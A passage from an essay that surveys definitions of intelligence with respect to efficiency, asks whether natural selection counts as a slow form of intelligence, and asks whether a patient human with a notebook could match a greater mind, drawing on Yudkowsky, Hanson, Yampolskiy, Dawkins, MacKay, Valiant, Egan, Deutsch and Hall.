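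Many AI researchers include limits on resources in the definition itself. Newell and Simon wrote in 1976 of appropriate behavior "within some limits of speed and complexity". *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (Yudkowsky, 2008) quotes Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, who defined intelligence as the power to rapidly find an adequate solution in what looks to observers like an immense search space. Exhaustive search fails this test because it is rapid only when the space is small. But the definition also depends on what the observer knows. Searching a directory of a billion entries looks like an immense task until the observer learns that the entries are in alphabetical order, so that 30 checks are enough.

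The inventor Ray Kurzweil, quoted by Legg and Hutter, defines intelligence as the ability to make optimal use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals. Taken literally, this sets no minimum for what a system achieves. The machine that searched a directory by halving made optimal use of its steps, but it could only look up names. Such a definition also needs a condition on the range or difficulty of the goals.

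The AI researcher Pei Wang defines intelligence as the ability to adapt to one's environment with insufficient knowledge and resources, so a system can show intelligence only when these are scarce. His definition excludes a complete lookup table, which has an answer to everything and never adapts, and an exhaustive search, which succeeds only if it gets as much time as it needs. Legg and Hutter's objection about powerful new machines applies most directly to Wang's definition, since a machine that always had enough resources would not count as intelligent however much it achieved. Wang could answer that no machine always has enough resources, because every finite machine eventually meets a problem too large for it.

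Hibbard finds Wang's argument convincing. He combines it with Lloyd's estimate, under which the universe is a machine with a finite number of possible states, and proposes a score based on finite environments, possibly with more time for the more complex ones. He also shows that Legg and Hutter's score depends heavily on the universal machine they use to measure program length. He constructs a machine on which the program for one favored environment is a single bit long and the programs for all other environments are so long that those environments hardly count. If the favored environment is chess, Deep Blue scores close to the maximum. At the other extreme, he proves that every agent gets the same score if all environments of the same size count equally and none ever returns to an earlier state, because the past contains no information about the future. One agent can outperform another on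 average only if the environments that count most contain regularities to exploit.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has proposed a measure called efficient pragmatic general intelligence. It scores how well an agent achieves goals in different environments, giving more weight to the goals and environments that are more likely in practice, and then adjusts the score for the computational resources the agent used.

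Yampolskiy (2011), in *Efficiency Theory*, treats exhaustive search, or brute force, as the zero point of intelligence. He defines intelligence as the ability to design algorithms that are more efficient than brute force, and general intelligence as the ability to do so across a variety of problems. Brute force gives exact answers to very hard problems, but inventing or understanding it takes very little intelligence. In Yampolskiy's example, someone can send a pair of large numbers by writing them out, or by sending only their product and leaving the recipient to factor it. Both messages determine the same two numbers, but recovering them from the product may take an enormous amount of computation.

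This definition matches what many people would expect. Exhaustive search shows no intelligence, and neither does the lookup table, because Yampolskiy also counts spelling out every symbol of a compressible text as brute force. The slowed person loses no intelligence, because they still use the same efficient methods.

Levin's search is a harder case because it uses brute force to find a program that may itself be efficient. It counts as intelligent if finding an efficient algorithm is enough. If the search must be efficient too, Yampolskiy needs a second baseline for methods of finding algorithms. Another difficulty is that some problems, such as finding a name in a shuffled directory, allow nothing better than brute force, so nobody can show intelligence by solving them. Yampolskiy similarly says that intelligence has an upper limit if someone proves that no efficient algorithm exists for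 the hard problems of complexity theory.

### Yudkowsky, Hanson and dividing by resources

In 2008 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about whether efficiency could be part of a numerical measure of intelligence. Yudkowsky had once heard a senior AI researcher suggest measuring an AI system's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth. In *Optimization* (2008), he objected that these measure what the system uses rather than what it achieves. He compared the suggestion to judging programmers by the number of lines they write, which the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said we should regard as lines spent, not lines produced. Yudkowsky proposed dividing what a system achieves by the resources it uses.

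Yudkowsky measures achievement as optimization power (*Measuring Optimization Power*, 2008). To calculate it, we rank all possible outcomes by how much the system prefers them and find what share are at least as good as the one it achieved. Each halving of that share adds one bit. For example, a lock with 20 switches has 1,048,576 settings. If only one setting opens it, opening it counts as 20 bits, but if 1,024 settings do, it counts as 10. Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", so a system also has to succeed at many different kinds of task.

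If we don't divide optimization power by the resources used, the best method will usually be exhaustive search, as a reader of *Optimization* pointed out. Someone later replied that optimization power already accounts for resources, because it depends on the outcome a system actually achieves. For example, an AI that will be destroyed in a year achieves nothing if it spends that year on an unfinished search. But exhaustive search then gets one score if it has ten minutes and another if it has ten years. A score based on outcomes measures a whole system, including its hardware and deadline, rather than the intelligence of its method.

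Hanson thought dividing by resources made little sense. He recommended what economists call a production function, which describes how output depends on each input. For a bakery, the inputs might be ovens, flour and bakers, and the function would show how many more loaves one extra oven would produce. He admitted that it would be hard for minds to be described this way, because someone would have to decide which inputs and features count as intelligence.

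Yudkowsky conceded that simply dividing bits by operations was naive. Suppose that one mind achieves 40 bits using a trillion operations, and another achieves 80 bits using two trillion. Both achieve 40 bits per trillion operations, but he thought the second was probably much better designed.

The example is a stronger objection to dividing by resources than he suggested. Each extra bit halves the target, so blind guessing takes about 2ⁿ guesses to hit an n-bit target. For 40 bits that is about 1.1 trillion guesses, so if each guess takes one operation, the first mind does hardly better than blind guessing. For 80 bits it is about 1.2 × 10²⁴, so the second mind is about 600 billion times more efficient than blind guessing. Yet division gives both minds the same score. Division also favors giving up early. A single random guess achieves about 1.4 bits on average and takes one operation, so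 a process that guesses once and stops would count as more than thirty billion times as intelligent as either mind.

Comparing each mind with blind guessing, in the spirit of Yampolskiy's definition, would correct this. The first mind would then score almost nothing, and the second about 39 bits, because halving the number of guesses 39 times leaves roughly two trillion. But this comparison still gives too much credit for easy problems. A reader of *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* imagined a program that must output ten million binary digits with no two neighbors the same. Only two strings qualify, so success is worth 9,999,999 bits. If the digits had to form a pleasant song instead, far more strings would qualify, so success would be worth fewer bits, even though writing the song is much harder.

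Yudkowsky replied that alternating digits seem easy because we think of a short program for them without noticing any effort. For someone who could only try random strings and learn whether they passed, the digits would be harder than the song. If he is right, the intelligence lies in finding the program, and a measure that counts only the resources needed to run it leaves out most of the resources used.

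It is also unclear when to start counting resources. Yudkowsky notes that Deep Blue's programmers had to create it only once, while the machine has to search for good moves in every game. Similarly, a giant lookup table uses very few steps if we start counting when it receives a question, but an astronomical number if we include the work of filling it in.

Yudkowsky doubted that a production function would do better. Asking how much output one more unit of a resource adds still means dividing output by resources. Division makes sense for interchangeable goods such as loaves, but a second copy of a file is worth almost nothing to someone who already has the first. Economists can use market prices to compare different goods, but then the measure is only as good as the judgment of the people who set the prices. They also can't use prices to measure the intelligence of a whole economy, since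 the economy produces those prices. And if a mind prefers two more units of processing power to one more unit of memory, an observer can't tell whether the memory is really worth less or the mind uses memory badly.

He eventually called division "handwaving", a way of reminding people to pay attention to resources. He suggested that we might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one mind ranks above another if it performs better with the same resources. If one mind achieves more but also uses more, the ordering may leave them unranked. Another reader observed that this applies to the minds that achieve 40 and 80 bits, because nobody has said how well either would do with the other's resources. The giant table and the program that models Aunt Bertha are similarly hard to rank, because the table uses fewer steps but vastly more memory. In a partial ordering, an exhaustive search is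 less intelligent than a method that gets the same results with less of everything, but there is no point at which a process stops being intelligent.

A later commenter objected that in ordinary English, intelligence means power, not efficiency. If an AI on a supercomputer thinks like a third-grader, and one on a phone thinks like a second-grader with a thousandth of the resources, we call the one on the supercomputer more intelligent. This is the same argument as Legg and Hutter's rat example, and it is right about which machine is more intelligent. But both machines can think to some extent, so the example leaves open whether something could be so wasteful that it wasn't thinking at all. Ordinary usage is also a weak guide to extreme waste, because people mostly compare the intelligence of other people, whose brains use similar amounts of energy.

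### Testing minds of any speed

Definitions that include efficiency need a measure of the resources used, and the simplest is time. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, doubt that a very slow agent can be as intelligent as a very quick one that gets the same results. They also worry that if the definition ignores time, an exhaustive search might count as intelligent and building an intelligent system would seem easier than it is. They acknowledge that psychologists usually distinguish tests of speed from tests of potential, and treat intelligence tests as tests of potential. One reason is that a dull person may be unable to solve a hard problem even with unlimited time. Universal search weakens that argument for problems whose answers can be checked.

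Legg and Hutter's framework could take speed into account if the environment continued without waiting for the agent and treated a missing response as a decision to do nothing. Someone would then have to choose how long each cycle lasts, and Hernández-Orallo and Dowe point out that a few seconds would suit humans but not agents that are much faster or slower.

A time limit also lets agents inflate their scores. If rewards add up over a fixed period, a fast agent that is only slightly better than random can win by acting very often. If the test averages the rewards instead, an agent can act at random until it is ahead and then stop. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe prevent this by counting fewer of an agent's actions if it stops early. An agent that makes ten moves in the first ten seconds of a 100-second test and then rests gets credit only for its first move. They also let rewards range from −1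 to 1 and use environments in which random behavior gets an average reward of zero.

Their test starts by giving the agent a microsecond in a very simple environment. Each later round uses a new environment and lasts 50% longer than the one before. The environments become more complex when the agent does well and simpler when it does badly. The final score is the average over all rounds. The examiner can stop at any time, but a longer test gives a more reliable score.

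An agent that needs a second for each action scores nothing in the first 35 rounds, but those rounds take less than three seconds in total. The same agent slowed a million times scores nothing in the first 69, which take about a month. The slowdown adds only 34 scoreless rounds because the time allowed per round grows so quickly. The test therefore compresses differences in speed, but their effect is still large in practice. A ten-minute test has time for about 48 rounds, so the agent that needs a second per action can score in only 13 of them, and the slowed version scores in none.

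Hernández-Orallo and Dowe say that speed matters less the longer the test lasts. They also give a version that counts cycles instead of seconds, so a slow agent can score as well as a fast one but takes longer to test. The version that counts seconds can't distinguish low speed from low efficiency. Running an exhaustive search on faster hardware would raise its score, and slowing an agent down would lower its score, though neither change affects how efficient the method is.

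### Disregarding polynomial differences

Another approach is to ignore moderate differences in resource use. In an online discussion, someone proposed that one program is more intelligent than another if it does better with the same resources. A contributor objected that trivial details of the programming language could then decide the result. If the language had a built-in instruction for multiplying tables of numbers that was twice as fast as anything a programmer could write in it, a program would become more intelligent by using that instruction. The contributor suggested treating two programs as equal if each could match the other with a polynomial increase in computation. The proposer agreed, and thought differences within that limit reflected implementation rather than real intelligence.

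This rule would rank an exhaustive search through answers far below a method that avoids exponential growth. But it would rank Levin's search equal to the best program it could find, even though Levin's search is slower by an enormous fixed factor. It would also count Strassen's method for multiplying tables of numbers as mere implementation, although the method was a real mathematical discovery.

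### What the definitions imply

None of these definitions gives a number for the minimum efficiency that intelligence requires. Yampolskiy's comes closest because it sets the minimum at brute-force search, so even a slight improvement on that would show a little intelligence.

Few of these researchers considered all three cases below, so most entries are inferences from their definitions. The exhaustive search tries possible answers and has as much time as it needs, unless the definition sets a limit. The slowed human takes the same steps a million times more slowly.

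| Definition | Exhaustive search | Lookup-table machine | Slowed human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Intelligent if it succeeds in enough environments | Intelligent if the table is large enough | Same score as before |
| Dobrev, finite life | Passes if it finds good moves | Passes if it covers the test worlds | Same result as before |
| Lenat and Feigenbaum | Fails because it is not rapid | Passes because it answers at once | Fails because it is not rapid |
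| Kurzweil | Uses time badly | Uses memory badly | Uses steps well but achieves little per hour |
| Wang | Fails if it depends on unlimited time | Fails because it does not adapt | Passes |
| Goertzel | Close to zero | Close to zero if memory counts | Same score per step |
| Yampolskiy | Not intelligent | Not intelligent | As intelligent as before |
| Yudkowsky, dividing by resources | Close to zero after a long search | Depends on the relative cost of steps and memory | Same score per operation |
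| Yudkowsky, partial ordering | Below any method that gets the same results with less | No ranking against a smaller program that takes more steps | Equal to a normal human in steps, lower if time counts |
| Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, with a clock | Zero unless the hardware is fast enough | High if it covers the environments and answers at once | Zero until the rounds are long enough |
| Disregarding polynomial differences | Far below methods that avoid exponential growth | Low if memory counts | As intelligent as before |

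## Is natural selection a slow form of intelligence?

Natural selection has run for almost four billion years. Organisms make imperfect copies of themselves, some copies leave more descendants than others, and the genes responsible for the difference become more common. This process has produced impressive results, such as eyes and wings, but with enormous waste and without any understanding of them.

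### Selection and blind search

The biologist Richard Dawkins wrote a small program for *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986) to show how much selection differs from blind search. Its task is to produce a line from *Hamlet*, "Methinks it is like a weasel", which has 28 characters including spaces. With 26 letters and a space, there are 27²⁸ possible strings of that length, or about 10⁴⁰. A computer that tried a billion a second would need about 4 × 10²³ years to go through them all.

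Dawkins's program starts with a random string and copies it many times, with occasional errors. It keeps the copy that most resembles the target, then repeats the process with that copy. In three runs, it reached the target after 43, 64 and 41 generations.

To see why this is so quick, suppose each generation consists of 100 copies with one random error each, and the program keeps the parent if no copy is better. When ten characters are right, about one copy in 40 is an improvement, so nearly every generation makes progress. When only one character is still wrong, about one copy in 728 corrects it, so this last step takes about eight generations. The whole search takes 46 generations on average, or 4,600 strings instead of 10⁴⁰.

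The program succeeds because a partly correct string counts as better than a completely wrong one. If selection favored only the finished line, every other string would be equally bad and the program would do no better than guessing.

Dawkins pointed out that his program has a distant target and evolution has none. An organism survives because of traits that help it now, whether or not it resembles some later design. The program also makes each correct letter useful by itself, while many changes to an organism help only in combination with others. Its best copy becomes the parent of the whole next generation, whereas a useful mutation has to spread through a population.

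Real evolution must still be far better than blind search. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky puts evolution's resources at 3.85 billion years and 10⁴⁴ experiments. That many blind guesses could have found Dawkins's line thousands of times over, but couldn't have covered every string of 31 characters. DNA has only four letters, so the same number of guesses would cover every sequence of up to about 73 letters, but a typical gene has hundreds or thousands.

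### How fast a useful mutation spreads

*Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* (Yudkowsky, 2007) uses two standard formulas from population genetics. If a mutation raises the average number of offspring by a fraction s, the probability that it spreads is only about 2s, because its first few carriers may die by chance. If it does spread, it takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to reach everyone in a population of N, where ln is the natural logarithm.

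A mutation that gives a 3% advantage, which is large for a single mutation, fails to spread 94% of the time. When it does spread, it takes 768 generations to do so in a population of 100,000. In a population of a million, with one copying error per hundred million DNA letters, a particular mutation appears about once every hundred generations. On these figures, the average wait for a copy that spreads is about 1,700 generations, and spreading takes another 900. For a species with 20-year generations, one small improvement takes roughly 50,000 years.

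Improvements that depend on each other take longer to evolve, because the second is unlikely to spread until the first is common. Yudkowsky imagines a gene B that gives a 5% advantage, but only to organisms that have gene A. While 1% of the population has A, the average advantage of B is 0.05%, so its probability of spreading through the population is only 0.1%.

### Information gained per generation

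A population can also improve many genes at once, so the time one mutation takes doesn't measure how fast evolution works as a whole. A better measure is how much information selection adds in each generation. If a couple has four children and only two survive to reproduce, selection has picked out half of the children, which adds one bit. If the couple has 16 children and two survive, selection has picked out an eighth, which adds three bits.

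In *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, Worden (2022) defends a limit of this kind, which he first derived in 1995. With an average of N offspring per couple, a species gains at most about log₂(N/2) bits per generation in the long run, whether or not it reproduces sexually. He counts information in observable traits. For example, a population gains one bit when it goes from an even mixture of blue and brown eyes to blue eyes only. All traits under selection share this limit, so Worden expects the design of the brain to gain less than one bit per generation. Two million years of human evolution is about 100,000 generations, so the brain's design would have gained less than 100,000 bits, or about 12 kilobytes. He concludes that nearly all of the design of the human brain was already present in other mammals.

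The physicist David MacKay got a very different result for species that reproduce sexually. *Why have sex?* (MacKay, 2002) describes a population in which each genome is a string of G bits. Each bit is either good or bad, and an organism's fitness is its number of good bits. Each generation, the population doubles and then the fitter half survives.

Without sex, all variation comes from mutation. Once most of the bits in the genome are good, a random mutation is more likely to do harm than good, so a higher mutation rate produces more variation for selection to act on but also lowers average fitness. MacKay calculates that even at the best mutation rate, the population gains only about one bit per generation.

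With sex, a child gets each bit at random from one parent or the other. Some children get more good bits than their parents and some get fewer, but the average stays the same. The spread is proportional to √G, as it is for the number of heads in G coin tosses. Keeping the fitter half then raises the average by a similar amount. Sex also brings together improvements from different lineages. Without it, two useful mutations in separate lineages compete, and the losing one has to arise again in descendants of the winner.

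By MacKay's formulas, if half the bits in a 1,000-bit genome are good at the start, a large sexual population gets them all right in about 80 generations, while an asexual one with a low mutation rate needs about 1,400. For a genome of 10⁸ bits, sex could speed up evolution by a factor of around 10,000. *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) likewise reports that a population gains one unit of information per generation without sex and the square root of the number of genes with it.

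These results depend on several assumptions. The population must be large and must already contain a good version of nearly every bit, because sex only reshuffles existing versions. Selection must sort organisms strictly by fitness. Most importantly, the bits' effects on fitness must add up independently, as the correct letters do in Dawkins's program.

Worden calls this last assumption absurd. A protein works only if it folds into the right shape, which depends on its whole sequence, and a chain of chemical reactions fails if a single enzyme is missing. In such cases fitness is more like a product than a sum, so one factor of zero makes the result zero. MacKay anticipated part of this objection and simulated a population in which bits affected fitness in pairs. Sex was a disadvantage early on, because it broke up good pairs, but the sexual population eventually became fitter.

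A pair of bits is much simpler than a protein, so this answers only part of Worden's objection. MacKay's higher rate is most plausible for traits such as height, which many genes each affect a little, and Worden's limit is more plausible for new biological machinery. Their measures also differ, since MacKay counts good bits in the genome and Worden counts changes in traits. Researchers are still proposing new measures. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (Peck, 2025) proposes one that could also apply to selection between groups.

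In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Yudkowsky argued that mammals can maintain at most about 100 million meaningful DNA letters, or 25 megabytes, because copying errors would destroy anything more. His own simulation of a sexual population contradicted this, and he told readers not to cite the calculation. Using a faster version of the program, Wei Dai found that the limit was proportional to the inverse square of the error rate, which is the result the 2011 paper gives for species with sex and free reshuffling of genes. At one error per hundred million letters, the theoretical limit is 10⁸ letters without sex and 10¹⁶ with it, so Yudkowsky's figure was about right for an asexual species.

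By most of these estimates, a person still learns much faster than a species can evolve. Someone who memorizes which of 1,000 words is the translation of a foreign word gains about ten bits. At one bit per generation, a species needs ten generations to gain as much.

### "Stupid by human standards"

Yudkowsky agrees that evolution is an optimizer, since it produces outcomes that chance almost never would. But he defines intelligence as efficient optimization, and in *Optimization* he calls evolution "stupid by human standards" because human engineers need far less time and material. He expects engineers with 3.85 billion years and 10⁴⁴ experiments would produce things vastly better than anything in biology. As evidence, he points out that people have built rockets and nuclear power plants after only about four hundred years of accumulating scientific knowledge, although they can't yet build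 a self-replicating machine the size of a butterfly.

No one can run this comparison, but the difference in pace makes his prediction believable. A defender of evolution could object that the engineers have an unfair advantage because they start with brains that evolution took billions of years to produce. But we don't normally count people's evolutionary history when we judge how efficiently they think, and if we did, the engineers could never be more efficient than evolution.

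Yudkowsky explains how natural selection differs from a human programmer. A programmer can design a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. She can make a part that is useless now because she knows what she will add later, change several parts at once, learn from a single failed test, and decide which changes are worth trying. Natural selection does none of this. Each variant is a living organism, and the only result that counts is how many descendants it leaves.

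### Can evolution learn to search better?

Critics reply that Yudkowsky is describing evolution at its crudest, and that evolution has also improved the way it searches. Sex, for example, evolved and then made further evolution faster. Transposons, which are stretches of DNA that copy themselves or move around the genome, create larger changes than single-letter errors do. Some bacteria copy their DNA less accurately under stress, so they produce more variants when the existing ones are failing. When a whole gene is accidentally duplicated, one copy can change while the other keeps doing its job. Yudkowsky accepts that this lets complex proteins evolve faster than a letter-by-letter calculation suggests.

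In MacKay's simulations, a population whose genes affected fitness independently became fitter faster than one whose genes interacted. He therefore expects selection to favor genomes whose genes act independently, which would be another way for the search to improve. If he is right, evolution could have brought genomes closer to the additive assumption that Worden rejects.

These improvements seem to need foresight, because selection can't favor a trait for benefits that arrive only after many generations. Richard Watson and Eörs Szathmáry addressed this problem in *How Can Evolution Learn?* (2016) by comparing evolution with learning. A student who has practiced on old exam questions can often answer a new one without foreseeing it, because it has something in common with the old ones. Watson and Szathmáry argued that past selection can similarly shape how organisms develop, so that random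 mutations tend to produce useful variants.

Suppose the environment alternately favors long legs and short ones, and animals whose left and right legs differ in length always do badly. A lineage in which a single gene controls the length of both legs will produce fewer lopsided offspring, so selection favors that arrangement immediately. If a later environment favors legs longer than any before, one mutation can lengthen both legs equally. This works only while new problems resemble old ones, but the same is true of people who learn from experience.

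The computer scientist Leslie Valiant made the comparison mathematically precise in *Evolvability* (2009). He treats an organism as following a rule that links conditions to responses, such as producing an enzyme when two chemicals are both present. A type of rule counts as evolvable if mutation and selection can get close to the best rule in polynomial time with a polynomial-sized population. Valiant showed that evolution in this sense is a restricted form of learning, because selection responds only to how well a rule does on average over many cases, while an ordinary learner can examine individual cases.

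The restriction matters a great deal for some problems. Suppose there are 1,000 conditions, and the right response depends on whether an odd or even number of certain ones are present. The organism has to evolve a rule that uses the right ones. A learner who sees the correct responses can write each case as an equation and solve the set by elimination, using little more than 1,000 cases. Selection works without the correct responses. If all combinations of conditions are equally common, a rule that uses the wrong conditions gives the right response exactly half the time, even if it is wrong about only one. An almost correct rule is therefore no fitter than any other wrong rule, and evolution has to search through some 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rules.

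Valiant's result partly supports both sides. Evolution can learn, and it can solve some problems without an exponential search. But it makes poor use of the information in each experience, and more time doesn't change that.

### Scoring a search against a random walk

Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, propose a measure of biological intelligence that needs no brain. They describe a problem by the states a system can be in, the moves it can make, the moves that physics forbids, a way of ranking the results, and how far ahead the system can look. The score is

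K = log₁₀(τ_blind / τ_agent)

where τ_agent is the expected cost of the organism's own search and τ_blind is the expected cost of a random walk through the same problem. Researchers can measure the cost in seconds or energy, for example. A score of 0 is no better than chance, and each extra point means that the search is ten times cheaper.

The simplest case is an amoeba that follows a chemical trail to food 100 micrometers away. It arrives in about 100 seconds, while wandering at random would take about 17,500 seconds. The amoeba's score is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of those times, or about 2.2.

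The other case is a flatworm in a solution of barium chloride. The chemical destroys most worms' heads within three days, but by day 37 they have grown new heads that tolerate it. About 2,700 genes differ in activity between the new heads and normal ones. Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose the worm needed to change ten particular genes. There are 5.6 × 10²⁷ possible sets of ten, and if each of the worm's 100,000 stem cells tried a new set every 30 hours, trying them all would take about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds. The worm took about 3 × 10⁶ seconds, so it scores 21.

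The worm's score depends heavily on the imagined random search. If a billion different sets of genes would have worked, the score would fall to about 12. If the search had to cover all of the worm's roughly 138,000 known gene sequences instead of 2,700, it would rise to about 38. Chis-Ciure and Levin acknowledge that K is only as reliable as the random baseline. They also don't show that the worm searched at all. It might have inherited a general response to poisons, in which case much of the searching happened during its evolution.

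Chis-Ciure and Levin's formula can be used to make a rough estimate of evolution's score, though they don't give one themselves. The last two rows below are extrapolations. The final row assumes that a simple bacterium needs 100,000 exact DNA letters, and it counts every experiment in the history of life as part of evolution's search.

| Search | Cost of blind search | Actual cost | K |
|---|---|---|---|
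| Amoeba reaching food | 17,500 seconds | 100 seconds | 2.2 |
| Flatworm adapting to barium | 6 × 10²⁷ seconds | 3 × 10⁶ seconds | 21 |
| Dawkins's program, 100 copies per generation | 10⁴⁰ strings | 4,600 strings | 36 |
| Evolution producing a bacterium | 10^60,206 sequences | 10⁴⁴ experiments | about 60,160 |

Evolution scores extremely high, but so does Dawkins's program, which beats the worm with a few lines of code. High scores are easy to get when the space of possibilities is enormous and partial success counts. If engineers could design the same bacterium with a million experiments, they would score 60,200, only 38 points more than evolution, but that difference means evolution used 10³⁸ times as many experiments. Evolution can therefore be vastly better than chance and vastly worse than an engineer, and people who disagree about whether it is intelligent may just be comparing it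 with different things.

### What separates evolution from a mind

The two sides therefore disagree less about efficiency than they seem to. Yampolskiy defines anything better than brute force as showing some intelligence, so evolution easily qualifies. Yudkowsky merely ranks it below human engineers.

Generality doesn't distinguish natural selection from intelligence either, since the same process adapted bacteria to hot springs and camels to deserts. Without human intervention, it solves only problems whose solutions help organisms reproduce, but plant breeders can apply it to other problems by choosing which plants to keep.

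A more serious difficulty is identifying evolution's goal. *An Alien God*, another of Yudkowsky's essays, argues that there are as many evolutions as there are breeding populations. Selection makes rabbits better at escaping foxes and foxes better at catching rabbits, so evolution as a whole isn't achieving any single result. Even within one population, gene A may displace B, B displace C, and C displace A. Yudkowsky says such a cycle can't count as optimization because the outcomes have no consistent ranking. This is a good reason not to treat evolution as one agent with one purpose. But a single population adapting to a cold climate does move steadily towards better insulation, and the exhaustive search has no purpose beyond the test someone gave it.

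Evolution's lack of foresight is the most important difference and the main reason evolution is inefficient. Suppose an improvement needs three particular mutations, and having only one or two of them is fatal. All three must then occur in the same birth. At one error per hundred million DNA letters, the chance is about 10⁻²⁴, so a species with a million births per generation would wait about 10¹⁸ generations. The wait would grow exponentially, by a factor of a hundred million for each further mutation required. An engineer who understood the design could make all three changes at once.

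An engineer can do this only with a model that predicts how the parts will work together. Without one, she would do no better than natural selection, like someone trying to open a combination lock that gives no sign when one digit is right. Where each small improvement helps by itself, selection can achieve a lot without a model. So how closely evolution resembles a mind or an exhaustive search depends on the problem.

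## Could a patient person with a notebook think whatever a greater mind thinks?

An engineer outdoes natural selection because she has a model of what she is building. Another mind might have models as far beyond ours as hers is beyond natural selection. But if a process can count as intelligent however slow and wasteful it is, perhaps a patient person could eventually reach the same results as that mind, only later.

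### Egan's notebook

The science-fiction writer Greg Egan expressed this view to the philosopher Russell Blackford, who posted an extract as *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009). Blackford asked about the blows science has dealt to human self-importance since Copernicus. Egan thought there was a limit to them. He believed humans have already crossed a threshold that puts us on an equal footing with any being that has mastered abstract reasoning.

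Egan compared two of his computers. His Amiga 500 from 1988 could carry out any computation that his 2008 iMac could, if he had the patience to swap floppy disks all day, except for responding to outside events in real time. He suspected that something similar is true of minds. Aliens with a billion-year head start would have plenty to tell us, but he thought we could understand it, "given enough patience, and a very large notebook".

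The argument depends on three premises. The first is that a machine that can perform a few basic operations can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory. Turing proved this for his machines. The second is that understanding works in a similar way, so every mind that reasons abstractly uses the same general-purpose tools. This is a guess, as Egan acknowledges. The third is that humans already have those tools.

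### Deutsch's universal explainers

David Deutsch, the physicist who founded the theory of quantum computation, makes a stronger claim in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019). He responds to the worry that artificial minds might one day be to humans as humans are to insects. He argues that all thinking is computation, and that any computer with a universal set of elementary operations can emulate any other. Since the brain is such a computer, he concludes that it can think anything an artificial mind can, limited only by speed and memory, and that technology can equalize both.

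Deutsch uses "thinking" only for processes that create explanations. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he holds that new explanations come only from guessing and then criticizing the guesses, so any mind that creates them must work in fundamentally the same way, whatever it is made of.

In *David Deutsch*, an interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Deutsch separates the argument about hardware from the one about software. The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that aliens might grasp something beyond quantum mechanics that we never could, just as apes can't grasp quantum mechanics. Their brains might have special hardware for such concepts. Deutsch answers that this hardware could only be another computer, connected to the rest of the brain by electrical signals and chemicals, and that an artificial device that computed the same signals could replace it. He says that if someone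 were born without the part of the brain needed for love, the right device would let them feel it.

In an earlier book, Deutsch also argued that anyone who thinks we couldn't understand something even with more speed and memory is claiming that the world is inexplicable, which he likened to believing in the supernatural. This conclusion is hasty, because someone who believes in greater minds can say that everything has an explanation, but that an alien could understand some explanations that we can't.

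### Emulating a greater mind by hand

The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall makes the argument more literally in an article for the Foresight Institute. He notes that one person may pass a test that another would never pass, even with unlimited time. But if an ordinary computer program could be superintelligent, anyone who could follow its instructions with paper and pencil would produce the same answers. In that sense, the intelligence needed to emulate the program is as powerful as any other.

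This argument requires only a program, a person who can carry out each step, and the fact that the steps determine the answer. Unlike Egan's argument, it doesn't depend on any assumption about human understanding.

Hall says working by hand would probably be a quadrillion (10¹⁵) times slower. At that speed, the man in the Chinese Room would need about 32 million years to work through one second of the program's thought. The table also shows how long the work would take if eight billion people shared it perfectly and never slept. That is a best case, because many steps have to wait for the results of earlier ones.

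| Program's thought | One person | Eight billion people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 32 million years | 35 hours |
| 1 minute | 1.9 billion years | 87 days |
| 1 hour | 114 billion years | 14 years |
| 1 day | 2.7 trillion years | about 340 years |

A person who did one step a second for fifty years would complete less than two millionths of a second of thought. Someone who had started at the big bang would by now have completed about seven minutes. If each step added one symbol to the notebook, with 2,000 symbols to a page, one second of thought would fill a stack of paper about 25,000 kilometers high. Erasing old work would save most of that paper, but the work would take just as long.

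### Who understands the answer?

Suppose the program needs ten seconds to answer a physics question. Working through the same steps by hand, the person writes down the last symbol after 320 million years. The answer may be in a language they can't read, about concepts they have never encountered.

This resembles Searle's Chinese Room, but the objection doesn't depend on his conclusion that programs never understand anything. Even if the program does understand physics, it is the running program that understands, and the person has only done the work of a processor. If eight billion people shared the work, each would carry out about 125,000 steps for every second of the program's thought, and none would know what the thought was about.

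If intelligence is defined by performance and the test has no deadlines, the person and the notebook together would still score as high as the program. So Hall is right that the two are equal in power, as long as "power" means the ability to produce answers, but it doesn't follow that the person could think the program's thoughts.

The objection is weaker against Egan, who expects us to learn from the aliens rather than emulate them. A student checking a long proof, for example, may at first see that each line follows from the one before without seeing why the theorem is true. Then she notices that twenty lines amount to one idea, tries the idea on an example of her own, and begins to understand. Her notebook holds what she isn't using at the moment, but she keeps bringing the important results back to mind, whereas a person carrying out Hall's emulation brings back almost nothing.

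A person can also understand some things without computing them. Deutsch told Patel that if the laws of physics included a function that no program could evaluate, we could still write it as f(x) and understand its properties. Because computing and understanding can each occur without the other, a theorem about computation cannot by itself show that we could understand everything. Deutsch seems to accept this, since he gives separate arguments about hardware and software.

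He would also put the extra memory in the person's brain rather than in a notebook. That answers the objection if the brain uses the new memory the way it uses its existing memory. But if an implant ran the whole superintelligent program and only gave the person its answers, the person would understand no more than someone copying symbols.

### An ant with a large enough surface

A very simple machine can be computationally universal. In 1962 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky described a universal Turing machine with only seven internal states and four symbols, which means at most 28 rules. An ant that reliably followed 28 rules for reading and leaving pheromone marks could carry out any computation, including emulating a person or a superintelligent alien, given a large enough surface and enough time. People discussing Egan's claim online have made this point about ants and trained chimpanzees,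 and a commenter on Egan's interview made a similar one about earthworms, which have neurons as we do.

Hardly anyone would conclude that the ant is our equal, and Egan doesn't have to, because his claim covers only beings that have mastered abstract reasoning. Someone else would have to train the ant, encode the program and lay out the first marks, whereas a person can choose to learn a new notation, notice a mistake in it and invent an abbreviation. These differences are important, but they don't affect what the two could compute once someone had supplied the rules. We therefore can't use Turing's theorem to locate Egan's threshold.

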